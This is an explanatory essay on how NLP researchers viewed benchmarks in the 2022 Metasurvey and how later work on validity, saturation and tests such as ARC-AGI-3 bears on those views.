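# What NLP researchers thought of benchmarks in 2022, and how evaluation changed afterward

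## What the 2022 survey asked about benchmarks, and what researchers answered

Natural language processing (NLP) is the field of computer science that builds systems to work with human language, for example by translating, summarizing or answering questions. Since the late 2010s its main tool has been the language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text. Researchers compare NLP systems mostly by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with scoring rules.

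In May and June 2022, eleven researchers, most of them at New York University, surveyed other NLP researchers about benchmarks and some thirty other disputed topics. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports the results of this survey, the NLP Community Metasurvey. Of the respondents who took a side, 88% agreed that the field focused too much on optimizing benchmark performance. Only 36% agreed that text-only benchmarks could, even in principle, measure how well a model understands language.

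### A benchmark at work: GLUE and SuperGLUE

GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), a set of nine English tasks released in 2018, is a good example of the benchmarks respondents were judging. Its makers kept the test answers private, so a team had to submit predictions to a server to get a score. A public leaderboard ranked systems by score, and the best score reported so far was called the state of the art. It rose quickly, from 66.5 for a system built on the ELMo model to 72.8 for OpenAI's GPT and 80.2 for Google's BERT. By July 2019 it was 88.4, 1.3 points above the estimate for non-expert humans.

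Models had so little room left to improve on GLUE that Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) released *SuperGLUE*, a harder successor with eight tasks. One item asks whether "My body cast a shadow over the grass" happened because the sun was rising or because the grass was cut. Every task counts equally in the overall score because Wang and colleagues had no fair way to weight them. SuperGLUE remained difficult for little longer than GLUE had. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) listed Microsoft's DeBERTa at the top of the leaderboard with 90.3, against 89.8 for humans, but noted that a higher average did not mean a higher score on every task. Two years later, the human baseline had fallen to eighth place, according to *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023).

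A single score of this kind can reward odd choices. One GLUE task was a set of pronoun puzzles on which no system made real progress for a long time. Many teams submitted the most common answer for every item, which didn't lower their average but didn't solve the puzzles either. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Denton and colleagues, 2021) described GLUE and SuperGLUE as having become "a general marker of progress for the NLP community". The Metasurvey cited that paper as background to its benchmark question. Alex Wang, Nikita Nangia, Julian Michael and Samuel Bowman worked on both the Metasurvey and SuperGLUE, so the question came in part from people who had built benchmarks themselves.

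### How the survey worked

The Metasurvey was modeled on the PhilPapers Surveys, in which David Bourget and David Chalmers asked philosophers for their own views and their guesses about other philosophers' views. Michael and colleagues targeted people who had co-authored at least two papers in three years at the main venues of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's professional society, and counted 6,323 of them. They advertised on Twitter, through the ACL's mailing list, at its 2022 conference in Dublin and by personal email, and offered a $10 charitable donation for each response. Of the 480 people who finished the survey, 327 met the publication criterion, about 5% of those eligible. All the published percentages are based on these 327 responses.

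Respondents marked each of 32 statements "agree", "weakly agree", "weakly disagree" or "disagree", with no neutral answer. The instructions were to pick a weak answer even if their view was only "depends, leaning negative". Respondents who could not choose could call the question ill-posed, say they had insufficient information, or decline to answer. The published agreement rate is the number who chose "agree" or "weakly agree" divided by the number who chose any of the four answers.

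After each group of statements came the meta-questions, which asked respondents to predict what share of the target population would agree. They chose one of five bins: 0–20%, 20–40%, 40–60%, 60–80% or 80–100%. To turn these choices into a mean prediction, Michael and colleagues treated each bin as its midpoint. If $n_k$ people choose the bin with midpoint $m_k$, and $N$ people answer in all, the mean is

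$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k m_k, \qquad m_k \in \{10, 30, 50, 70, 90\}.$$

In an invented group of 20 people, two choose 20–40%, five choose 40–60%, nine choose 60–80% and four choose 80–100%. The mean of the range midpoints is (2×30 + 5×50 + 9×70 + 4×90) / 20 = 65%.

This method caps the mean prediction at 90%, which matters for the benchmark result. For the mean to reach 88%, nine in ten respondents would have to choose the top bin and the rest the bin below it. So when a view is nearly unanimous, ordinary uncertainty is enough to pull the average prediction well below the true figure.

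### The answers

The statements that bear most directly on benchmarks and understanding are these, with the survey's own numbering:

| Statement, in short | Agreed | Mean prediction |
|---|---|---|
| The field focuses too much on optimizing benchmark performance (Q5-2) | 88% | 65% |
| The field focuses too much on scaling up models (Q5-1) | 72% | 58% |
| Text-only benchmarks can in principle measure understanding (Q4-3) | 36% | 47% |
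| Some text-only model could understand language (Q4-1) | 51% | 49% |
| Some model that also has images or sensor data could understand language (Q4-2) | 67% | 60% |

The full text of Q5-2 was "Currently, the field focuses too much on optimizing performance on benchmarks." This criticizes where effort goes, without mentioning leaderboards, and leaves open whether benchmarks are any good. A researcher could think them indispensable and still believe that too many papers are written only to raise a score by a point. In the abstract of the conference version, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2023) went further, writing that the community "greatly overestimates its own belief in the usefulness of benchmarks", although they had not asked respondents about usefulness.

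Q4-3 asked respondents whether they agreed that a model's scores on text-only benchmarks, whether for classifying text or for generating it, could in principle show how well it understands language. The 64% who disagreed may have had different reasons, and we don't know how many held each view. Some may think that no exchange of text could reveal understanding, and others that a long, free conversation could but a benchmark could not. Men were more likely than women to agree (43% against 21%).

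Q4-1 made a weaker claim than most summaries of it suggest. It said that "some generative model trained only on text" could, with enough data and computing power, understand language "in some non-trivial sense". Respondents could agree while believing only that such a model is possible. *Large language models converge toward human-like concept organization* (2023) reported the 51% as the share of the community willing to attribute understanding to large language models. It said the other 49% believed that the appearance of understanding is an illusion, which was not part of the question either. The survey paper may have encouraged this reading, since its charts carry the short label "LMs understand language", which respondents never saw.

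Michael and colleagues deliberately did not define "understand" in any of the questions about understanding. They told respondents to answer according to how they thought the community should use the word. Many respondents complained about this, though only 3–5% called any of the questions ill-posed.

In Q4-1, 51% of respondents agreed that a text-only model could understand language, but in Q4-3 only 36% agreed that text-only benchmarks could measure that understanding. At least roughly 15% must therefore believe that a model could come to understand language from text, but that no text-only benchmark could establish that it had.

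Another question, in a different format, asked where the most influential advances of the next ten years would come from. "Problem formulation and task design" was the top choice, with 33%, ahead of hardware and data scaling, better algorithms, and better data. Only 12% had predicted that it would come first. (A fifth of respondents seem to have entered their predicted rankings upside down, and Michael and colleagues reversed those before counting.) The preference for task design is consistent with the 88%, since writing a new benchmark is a form of task design, and someone tired of score-chasing may well want more work on creating benchmarks and less on raising scores. The answer is also a ten-year forecast, so it is the only one here that could be roughly checked against events, in 2032.

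### How far to trust the numbers

The 327 respondents were not a random sample. If they had been, the margin of error would be about 4 points on the 88% and 5 points on the 36%. US residents made up 58% of respondents but 35% of ACL members, while people in Asia and the Pacific made up 8% of respondents and 26% of members. For China, the figures were 3% and 9%. Academics made up 73% of the sample and are probably overrepresented, though nobody knows their true share of the target population. More than three quarters of respondents used Twitter to follow or discuss NLP research, and 37% had heard of the survey there.

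These skews matter more for some questions than for others. On Q4-1, 61% of US respondents agreed but only 31% of those in Europe did, so a sample with fewer Americans would probably have come out below 51%. How far below depends on the views of Asian researchers, very few of whom answered. Michael and colleagues decided against reweighting the results, partly because a handful of people would then have represented a whole continent. For Q5-2, the most likely source of distortion is the shortage of industry researchers. Agreement with it correlated strongly with the view that the field overdoes scaling, which correlated in turn with worry about the influence of private firms. That worry was much more common in academia (82%) than in industry (58%). A more balanced sample might have put agreement below 88%, but the skew would have to be enormous for the true figure to be below half.

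The percentages also leave out everyone who took no side. They made up less than 20% of respondents on every question and less than 10% on most, so 88% of those who took a side is at least 70% of all respondents. The total for agreement counts weak agreement the same as strong agreement.

The statements were also deliberately worded bluntly, and everyone saw the same version, so we can't tell how many would have rejected the opposite claim, that the field's attention to benchmarks is about right. Michael and colleagues suggested reading the answers as "something between objective beliefs and signaling behavior", meaning that a person may agree in order to push against apparent received wisdom or to side with a familiar camp. Complaining about benchmarks was a familiar position in 2022, so I expect some of the 88% agreed for these reasons.

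"What Do NLP Researchers Believe?" argues that the comparison between actual and predicted agreement is more reliable than either number alone, since vague or loaded wording affects both. That is true of wording, but the two numbers also describe different groups. Respondents were predicting the views of all 6,323 eligible authors, whereas the 88% describes only the 327 who answered. Part of the 23-point gap on Q5-2 could therefore come from who replied, and part from the ceiling that the bins impose. Respondents still seem to have underestimated agreement, because a mean of 65% means many of them guessed well below the top bin. The 11-point gap on Q4-3 is weaker evidence, because people who had no idea would also average about 47%.

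### Whether anyone asked again

Nobody appears to have repeated the Metasurvey, so there are no before-and-after measurements of researchers' opinions on benchmarks. Repeating a survey is feasible in this field. *Evolving Stances on Reproducibility* (Thomson et al., 2025) asked 149 researchers in 2022 and 149 in 2024 the same questions about reproducing results, and found that views had moved towards better practice.

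The nearest follow-up is *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 303 researchers between November 2024 and January 2025. Asked which abilities on a list current systems lacked, 36% ticked language understanding. Højer and colleagues took this as a change from the even split of 2022, but the comparison is shaky. Their question was about existing systems, while Q4-1 was about what some model could do, and their respondents included neuroscientists and cognitive scientists as well as NLP researchers. Leaving a box unticked is also a weaker commitment than agreeing that a system understands. Their result on testing is closer in spirit to Q4-3, with 62% saying that no adequate test of intelligence yet existed. However, Q4-3 was about whether language understanding, rather than intelligence, could be tested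 in principle.

### What later events can and cannot test

Without a second survey, the only way to check the 2022 views is to compare them with what happened to benchmarks afterward, which works better for some claims than others.

Whether the field put too much effort into benchmark scores is a judgment about priorities, and events can strengthen or weaken the reasons behind it. The effort looks worthwhile if higher scores accompanied better performance elsewhere and the tests still distinguished good systems from bad ones, but wasteful if the scores became less meaningful as they rose. The judgment also depends on what researchers would have achieved by doing something else, and there is no record of that.

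The claim that text-only benchmarks can in principle measure understanding is harder to test. Flaws in an existing benchmark don't refute it, since somemight design a better one. Even if a model got a perfect score, people who think understanding involves more than text can show would say the test measured something else. Researchers can establish whether particular tests track particular abilities that can be checked in other ways, but to conclude that a test measures understanding, they need a definition of the word, which the survey left to each respondent.

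In mid-2022, researchers underestimated how many of their colleagues shared their complaint about benchmarks. Later changes in models and benchmarks don't affect that finding, though a larger and better-balanced sample could have corrected the figure at the time. A new survey could show whether the gap has closed now that the 88% result is public.

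## The arguments for and against relying on benchmarks

Respondents who thought the field focused too much on benchmark scores could draw on several years of published criticism. Most critics wanted to keep benchmarks in some form. They disagreed with the defenders about how much researchers can learn from a score and how much competing for scores harms the field.

### The critics of scores and leaderboards

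*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* takes its title from a children's book in which Grover, a Muppet, visits a museum that is supposed to contain everything in the world. The rooms are arbitrary (one is for carrots), and a door marked "Everything Else" leads outside. Raji and colleagues thought GLUE was a similarly arbitrary collection. Its makers asked colleagues to suggest tasks, then filtered the 30 proposals largely on practical grounds such as licensing, complicated formats and too little room for improvement. They didn't start from a theory of what understanding language involves. The resulting tasks neglected negation and pragmatics (what speakers convey beyond their literal words).

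A high average on GLUE therefore shows that a model can do GLUE's tasks, but doesn't establish "general language understanding". Raji and colleagues objected to such broad claims, including Microsoft's statement in January 2021 that DeBERTa's SuperGLUE result was "an important milestone toward general AI". They accepted benchmarks for well-defined jobs such as transcribing speech, but didn't think adding more tasks would make a benchmark general. They recommended narrow tests with a stated purpose and, for broader questions, methods such as audits and error analysis.

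A defender of benchmarks can answer that every test is a sample. A driving test covers a few streets, and people accept it as evidence of how someone will drive on others. Raji and colleagues accepted a limited version of this argument for GLUE, which could in principle show whether a model can apply what it learned on one language task to another. But they denied that anyone had chosen the sample well enough to support a broader conclusion.

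Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2020), in *Utility is in the Eye of the User*, asked a different question: whether leaderboards reward the models that people want to use. Utility is the economists' word for the benefit a consumer gets from a product. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky treated the leaderboard as if it were a consumer of models, so that they could compare its "preferences" with those of real users. Put simply,

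$$U_{\text{leaderboard}} = g(\text{rank}), \qquad U_{\text{user}} = h(\text{accuracy}, \text{size}, \text{speed}, \text{fairness}, \dots).$$

Rank depends only on the score, so a team gains nothing on the leaderboard by making its model smaller, faster or fairer. Even accuracy counts only in steps, when one model overtakes another, whereas for a user any improvement is worth something. Suppose a model that counts short word sequences gets 78% on a task, an older neural network gets 81%, and a large BERT-based model gets 92%. Many users would be glad of a lightweight model at 85%, but nobody reaches the top by building one. (With only these three entries it would come second, so the argument needs a crowded leaderboard. The one for SNLI, a large set of sentence pairs, was crowded: most entries were big models that already scored above 85%.)

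Ethayarajh and Jurafsky acknowledged that researchers built more efficient models even though leaderboards didn't reward efficiency. DistilBERT, for example, was 40% smaller than BERT and 60% faster, and kept 97% of its performance. User demand evidently provides some of the incentive that leaderboards don't. The remedy they proposed was modest. Leaderboards should require teams to report size, speed and energy use, and could let each visitor weight these figures to get a personal ranking.

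Church and Kordoni (2022), in *Emerging Trends*, came closest to the Metasurvey's wording. Three months before the survey opened, they took it for granted that "SOTA-chasing" (from "state of the art") was unpopular. They used the term for papers that report record scores but contribute little of lasting value, and they blamed the practice on weak leadership and poor peer review.

One of their examples was MRQA, a 2019 competition in question answering. The organizers assembled 18 datasets, used six each for training, validation and testing, and congratulated the winners. By splitting the datasets in other ways, they could have learned when skill at one kind of question carries over to another, such as from questions written by paid workers to questions people typed into a search engine. Church and Kordoni preferred the approach of TREC, a long-running series of text-retrieval evaluations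 whose participants sign a form promising not to advertise their results. TREC also scores systems on shared data, so Church and Kordoni were objecting to the competition rather than the measurement. They also feared that linguists no longer felt welcome at ACL conferences, and that claims of superhuman scores would lead to an "AI winter", a collapse of interest and funding that has not happened.

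### What benchmarks replaced

The case for benchmarks rests largely on how the field worked before them. For *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues interviewed 26 NLP researchers between November 2022 and May 2023. The senior ones remembered a small field centered on a few American institutions, with "patient money" from DARPA, the US military's research agency, which asked for no particular results. Researchers showed their systems in toy demonstrations, and one recalled the performance metrics of the time as "Oh my God it does that?" Researchers all knew one another, so they could judge work through personal contact.

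The Common Task Framework, the basic arrangement behind benchmarks, dates from the 1980s. It consists of a public training set, a group of competitors with the same task, and a referee who scores their entries. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* describes it as a response to the charge that the field fell for glamorous theories that didn't perform. As the field grew, shared data and a shared score let unknown teams show that their methods worked. The framework also let researchers test ideas every hour instead of twice a year.

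Some of the people Gururaja and colleagues interviewed were enthusiastic about the change. One said that comparing results "really brought people together to exchange ideas", and others credited measurement with getting the field to drop methods that were elegant but worked badly. Other interviewees missed the earlier willingness to take risks. They said that after DARPA began to demand yearly metrics, around 2001, funders neglected ideas that didn't score well immediately, and that this held back neural networks until 2011. Benchmarks then helped neural networks return. Raji and colleagues criticized the photograph benchmark ImageNet as sharply as they did GLUE, but still thought deep learning could not have taken off without ImageNet.

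When interviewed, many participants still found benchmarks necessary, and nearly all found them increasingly insufficient. One said that the typical paper's immediate goal "has to be to get another 2%". An industry researcher said that most academic benchmarks "are not real tasks". Gururaja and colleagues recruited partly through recommendations and mostly report "some" or "many" instead of counts, so the interviews don't show how common each view was. ChatGPT also came out in the month the interviews began, which must have influenced the answers. But the interviews do show that the same person may consider benchmarks both indispensable and inadequate, which the Metasurvey's agree-or-disagree format could not capture.

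### Repairing benchmarks, and the risk of underclaiming

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, agreed that benchmarking in the field was "broken" and argued for repairing it. They wanted a high score to mean that a model performed the task robustly, at least on the kind of text tested. They also wanted correct answer keys, enough statistical power to detect real differences between models, and no reward for social bias.

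Correct answer keys are hard to produce. Most American English speakers would say that "Ed ate a burrito" does not imply "Ed ate a sandwich", but some people, including regulators, have said it does. Bowman and Dahl cited a finding that about 20% of the examples in several datasets testing this kind of inference were significantly ambiguous. A model can learn from the training data which answer people usually give, while a human who gives an honest opinion will sometimes be in the minority and be marked wrong. Part of a "superhuman" score may therefore come from skill at guessing the majority answer.

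The statistical problem gets worse as models improve. Going from 80% to 81% removes one error in twenty, and so does going from 98% to 98.1%. A few thousand test items are enough to detect the first improvement, but Bowman and Dahl estimated that the second would take about a hundred times as many. A common approximation is less severe. The number of items needed to detect a difference $d$ at accuracy $p$ grows in proportion to

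$$\frac{p(1-p)}{d^2},$$

which is 1,600 in the first case and 19,600 in the second, about twelve times as many. Either way the cost rises quickly. Bowman and Dahl reckoned that 500,000 examples, each labeled by ten people, would cost over $1 million, and asked readers to weigh that against the research time wasted when nobody can measure progress.

They opposed the popular shortcut of keeping only examples that some current model gets wrong. This guarantees a hard test, but a new model can then do well just by making different mistakes, because the test no longer includes the questions that would reveal those mistakes.

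Raji and colleagues did not think general benchmarks could be fixed. Their disagreement with Bowman and Dahl is narrower than it looks, because Bowman and Dahl wanted to test a specific task in a specific variety of language, and conceded that there was no general way to prove that a benchmark measures the ability it is meant to test.

Later in 2021, *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021) warned of the opposite error to hype, collecting cases in which researchers made current systems sound weaker than they were. In 2017, for example, two researchers showed that adding misleading text to reading passages cut a leading system's score from 81 to 39. By 2019 a newer model, XLNet, scored 69 on the same altered passages, but papers went on citing the 2017 result as if it described the latest systems. Bowman, who later co-wrote the Metasurvey, also sampled ten analysis papers from a 2021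 conference and found that none examined a model newer than summer 2019. This lag mattered a great deal because newer models could be far better than older ones. On SuperGLUE's pronoun puzzles, BERT had done slightly worse than chance, while DeBERTa got 96%.

Bowman worried that a company that can see its system working would have little reason to trust researchers who say it doesn't understand language, and might then ignore them when they correctly say the system does harm.

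### Whether text can teach understanding, or reveal it

The argument about understanding predates the Metasurvey's questions on it. In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) argued that training a system only to predict text "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning". They defined meaning as the relation between a piece of language and what the speaker intends to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language. Text supplies only the language, and in their view no amount of it can supply the intent.

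In their best-known illustration, two English speakers, A and B, are on separate desert islands and exchange messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus that has never seen the land taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the messages, and eventually cuts B off and answers in B's place. It handles small talk well, and when A describes a newly invented coconut catapult, it can pass as B by praising the idea. Then a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon out of them. The octopus can't help because it doesn't know what bears or sticks are.

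Bowman found the argument convincing under some definitions of meaning but not others, and thought people drew overly broad conclusions from it. The argument does not predict how well a model will do on text-only tasks. A translation system might have a rich internal model of the world and use it for every sentence, yet still count as working without meaning because it learned that model from language alone. The argument also makes no strong prediction about systems that learn from images as well.

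In an October 2020 blog post, Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford, granted that models only process symbols statistically but didn't think this ruled out understanding. He went further in a later interview, Luohan Academy's *Chris Potts*, saying there was a lot of evidence that models were "inducing a mapping from linguistic forms to concepts". If so, they have learned from form some of what Bender and Koller said they couldn't. Potts added that understanding language would not make models trustworthy, since people understand it and are not always trustworthy either.

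Julian Michael, later the first author of the Metasurvey, tried to sort out the dispute in *To Dissect an Octopus* (2020), which described the debate as sometimes marked by "outright confusion". Michael summarized one reply to the skeptics, that a model may appear not to understand because the questioner hasn't put the problem in a form the model can use. A skeptic can answer that the subject is human language, so it is right to ask the way people ordinarily do.

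William Merrill and colleagues (2021) studied the question mathematically in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*. People mostly assert things they believe, so their assertions are evidence of which expressions are equivalent. Merrill and colleagues proved that a learner can recover the equivalences from this evidence if each expression in the language has the same value wherever it appears. If an expression's value can change with context, as a variable's can in a computer program, the task can become impossible for any algorithm. Everyday language has many such expressions ("I", "here", "she"), so the result gives Bender and Koller some support. But the proof is about recovering the equivalences exactly, and a model might still come close.

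All these arguments are about what a model can learn, so respondents could consistently say that a text-only model might understand language but that no text-only benchmark could measure this. Similarly, a person might learn to swim from a very good book, but passing a written exam would be poor evidence that they could swim. A benchmark has a finite number of questions, and a model could answer all of them correctly in many ways, including by memorizing answers or relying on accidental clues. Real understanding may be one of those ways, but the score alone can't show which one the model is using. Someone who holds this view could still hope to find out by studying the model's internal workings or watching it act in the world.

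The octopus story gives text-only testing some support, though, because a text message exposes the octopus. Even on Bender and Koller's account, text can reveal a lack of understanding if the questioner is free to bring up something new. Benchmark designers have to fix their questions in advance, and they learn less from a pass than from a failure.

### Studies of what benchmarks measure

Psychologists have long had the same difficulty with personality and intelligence, which they can't measure directly in the way they measure height. Their standard for a good test is construct validity, the degree to which it measures the ability it is said to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies two of their criteria to AI. MATH and FrontierMath are both supposed to test mathematical reasoning, so models that do well on one should do well on the other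 (convergent validity). Their scores should also track each other more closely than they track scores on tests of something else, such as reading (discriminant validity). In the simplest statistical model, the score of model $i$ on benchmark $j$, measured from the average, is

$$x_{ij} = \lambda_j\theta_i + \varepsilon_{ij},$$

where $\theta_i$ is the model's ability, $\lambda_j$ is how strongly the benchmark reflects that ability, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ covers everything peculiar to that benchmark, including chance. If a single $\theta$ accounts for mathematics and reading scores equally well, researchers have no grounds for calling it mathematical ability.

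Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, checked how often benchmark-makers deal with such matters. They started with 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences up to 2024 and picked out the 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned both benchmarks and language models. They used GPT-4o mini, a small language model, to help narrow these to 522. Twenty-nine experts then selected 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark, and recorded what each benchmark was meant to measure and how.

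| What the 445 papers did | Share |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
| Compared it with other benchmarks of similar abilities | 35.2% |
| Compared models with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About 37% had contested definitions, or 47.8% of those that gave a definition. Bean and colleagues cited GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, as a good test that people can overinterpret. They judged it generally valid for grade-school mathematics, but its makers also presented it as a probe of informal reasoning, and doing well on it requires reading comprehension and arithmetic.

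These figures describe what papers reported. A benchmark can be valid even if its makers never explained why, so the review doesn't show what share of benchmarks is misleading. It also omits benchmarks that companies released without peer review. The experts' judgments were only moderately consistent. On 46 papers that two people reviewed, agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Still, that much disagreement is unlikely to have made a majority look like 16%.

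Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, tested models directly, starting from the question of why exams work for people. Let an interpretation of a concept be a function $f$ that labels every relevant piece of text as a valid or invalid use of it, and let $f^*$ be the correct interpretation. People misunderstand in a limited number of ways, which make up a set $F_h$ together with $f^*$. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. A few well-chosen questions $S$, which Mancoridis and colleagues call a keystone, can therefore rule out every human misunderstanding:

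$$f \in F_h \ \text{ and } \ f(x)=f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S \quad\Longrightarrow\quad f=f^*.$$

If models can misunderstand in ways that people don't, their interpretations may lie outside $F_h$, and they can pass $S$ without having $f^*$. Mancoridis and colleagues called this potemkin understanding, after the sham Potemkin villages.

Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and then use them. The definitions were right 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, the models still failed 40% of the tasks that involved producing an example, 40% of those that involved editing one, and about 27% of those that involved judging whether something was an example. (The published rate for judging is 0.55 because the researchers doubled it so that guessing would score 1.) In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme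 scheme, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then, when asked, recognized that it didn't.

The argument's weakest point is its assumption about people. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected that students also memorize definitions they can't apply, and that the study had no human comparison group. The post still guessed that people would fail less than 20–30% of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection. When they required a model to also classify several examples correctly in order to pass, its later answers improved only modestly.

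The seven models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.3, Qwen2-VL, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and DeepSeek's R1 and V3. Some automated checks also included OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini. All date from 2024 or early 2025. Nobody appears to have published the same tests on newer models, and assuming that the rates still hold would be the kind of underclaiming that Bowman described. Results already varied widely among these models. When Mancoridis and colleagues asked the models whether their own examples were valid, the answers were inconsistent about 32% of the time for GPT-4o and less than 2% for o3-mini.

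The study by Mancoridis and colleagues undermines the use of human exams as proof that a model understands. It is weaker evidence against text-only testing in general, because the researchers found the models' failures with their own text-only tests.

### The factual questions in dispute

Experiments can't settle what "understanding" should mean, but much of the rest of the dispute turns on facts:

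- Do models with higher benchmark scores also do better at work that people want done? Bowman thought that the field had made real progress on many problems, while some of the researchers interviewed in 2022–2023 thought the tests too far from real use.
- Can designers keep producing tests that are hard enough, with reliable answers, at a price the field will pay? Bowman and Dahl's program of repair depends on it.
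- Do current models still misapply concepts that they can define, and do they do so more often than people? This needs newer models and a human comparison group.
- Do leaderboards change what researchers build? If Ethayarajh and Jurafsky were right, more teams should work on small and fast models once leaderboards give credit for size and speed.

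## Whether benchmark scores still distinguish models and reflect ability

GLUE and SuperGLUE both soon became saturated, with the best models scoring so close to the maximum that researchers could no longer tell from the scores which was better. Saturation can mean that models have mastered a task or that the test has stopped measuring it. A test can stop measuring the task because of contamination, where its items or answers get into the training data and a model can score well from memory.

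### How many benchmarks are saturated

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured saturation on 60 text benchmarks. They drew candidates from developers' reports on new models and from widely cited papers, then added some to fill gaps, such as tests in several languages. For each benchmark they took the five best scores and compared the gap between first and fifth with the gap that chance alone might produce. If those two scores are $s_1$ and $s_5$, and $m$ is the effective number of test items, the saturation index $S$ is

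$$S = e^{-R^2}, \qquad R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\sqrt{\dfrac{s_1(1-s_1)}{m} + \dfrac{s_5(1-s_5)}{m}}}.$$

The denominator is the standard error of the gap, roughly how much the gap would vary with a new set of similar questions. $S$ is 1 when the top five models tie, and falls toward 0 as the gap grows relative to its standard error. Akhtar and colleagues called 0.7 or more "high" saturation and 0.9 or more "very high". Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 scored at least 0.7, including 14 that scored at least 0.9.

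These figures depend heavily on $m$. Normally it would be the number of items in the test, $n$. Akhtar and colleagues used $\sqrt{n}$ instead, because their benchmarks ranged from a few dozen items to hundreds of thousands, and with the full $n$ the largest would have had tiny standard errors and very low saturation. Suppose a test has 1,000 items, the best model scores 92% and the fifth scores 90%:

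| | $m = \sqrt{1{,}000} \approx 32$ | $m = 1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the gap | 7.2 points | 1.3 points |
| $R$ | 0.28 | 1.56 |
| $S$ | 0.93 | 0.09 |
| Label | very high | low |

The same scores get nearly opposite labels, and neither is quite right. With the full 1,000 items, saturation is labeled "low", but the gap between the two models is 1.56 standard errors, below the usual threshold of 1.96, so the test doesn't clearly separate them. With the reduced number of items, saturation would still be labeled "high" if the fifth model scored only 87.5%, a gap of 3.3 ordinary standard errors, which is very unlikely to be chance. The same arithmetic applies to any test with more than about 120 items, so a conventional significance test would probably find fewer than 29 saturated benchmarks.

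Akhtar and colleagues tested how much their results depended on their settings. Switching from $\sqrt{n}$ to $n$ barely changed the order of the benchmarks (the rank correlation was 0.92), but only 11 of the 60 (18%) stayed in the same one of five saturation bins. Comparing the top three models instead of the top five left 48% in the same bin. Their ranking of benchmarks from least to most saturated is therefore much more reliable than their finding that nearly half are saturated.

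A test can also count as saturated on the index when scores are low. Akhtar and colleagues treated the best score so far as the ceiling, so five models stuck at 20% would count as saturating a test. They called this "stagnation" and acknowledged that it is often hard to tell from saturation.

Of the many benchmark properties analyzed together, age and test size predicted saturation most consistently. The effect of age was small. About 43% of benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, compared with 55% of those over five years old, and the trend was not statistically significant on its own. The effect of size comes partly from the saturation formula, since more items mean a smaller standard error. Multiple-choice tests were no more saturated than tests with open-ended answers. Multilingual tests seemed to last longer than English ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average.

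Akhtar and colleagues found no difference in saturation between public and private test sets, and advised benchmark makers not to rely on secrecy alone. That may be good advice, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so one benchmark changes that group's saturation rate by 25 percentage points.

Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. One example was ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles meant to test reasoning on unfamiliar problems. Its first version has since become saturated, with ten entries now sharing a score of 98.5% in the results table of ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test. This tie gives an index of 1.

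### ARC-AGI-3: from under 1% to 100% in eight months

The third version, ARC-AGI-3, is an interactive test rather than an NLP benchmark, but it shows how quickly a test can now go from nearly impossible to solved. A model plays small turn-based games without being told the rules or the goal. The model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people, who can collectively solve every game.

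ARC Prize launched the test on March 25, 2026. Every leading model scored below 1%, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, got 0.5%, according to Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*. Five weeks later, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported nothing better. Then scores rose quickly:

| 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
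| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Mowshowitz (2026) quotes ARC Prize's November figures in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which also explains the two setups. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. In the adapted one, it also keeps its hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses old material when the conversation gets long.

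OpenAI had pressed for this change. Its *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reported in July that these two features raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that its official scores used one approach for everybody to keep comparisons fair. Since September it has reported both kinds of score. It is reasonable to measure both how models compare under identical conditions and how well each one performs with the tools its developer built for it.

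Whether ARC-AGI-3 is saturated therefore depends on the setup. The top five entries in ARC Prize's table, which seems to list each model's best result, are between 97.5% and 100%. But in the standard setup, GPT-6.2 Astra is still 30 points short of 100%.

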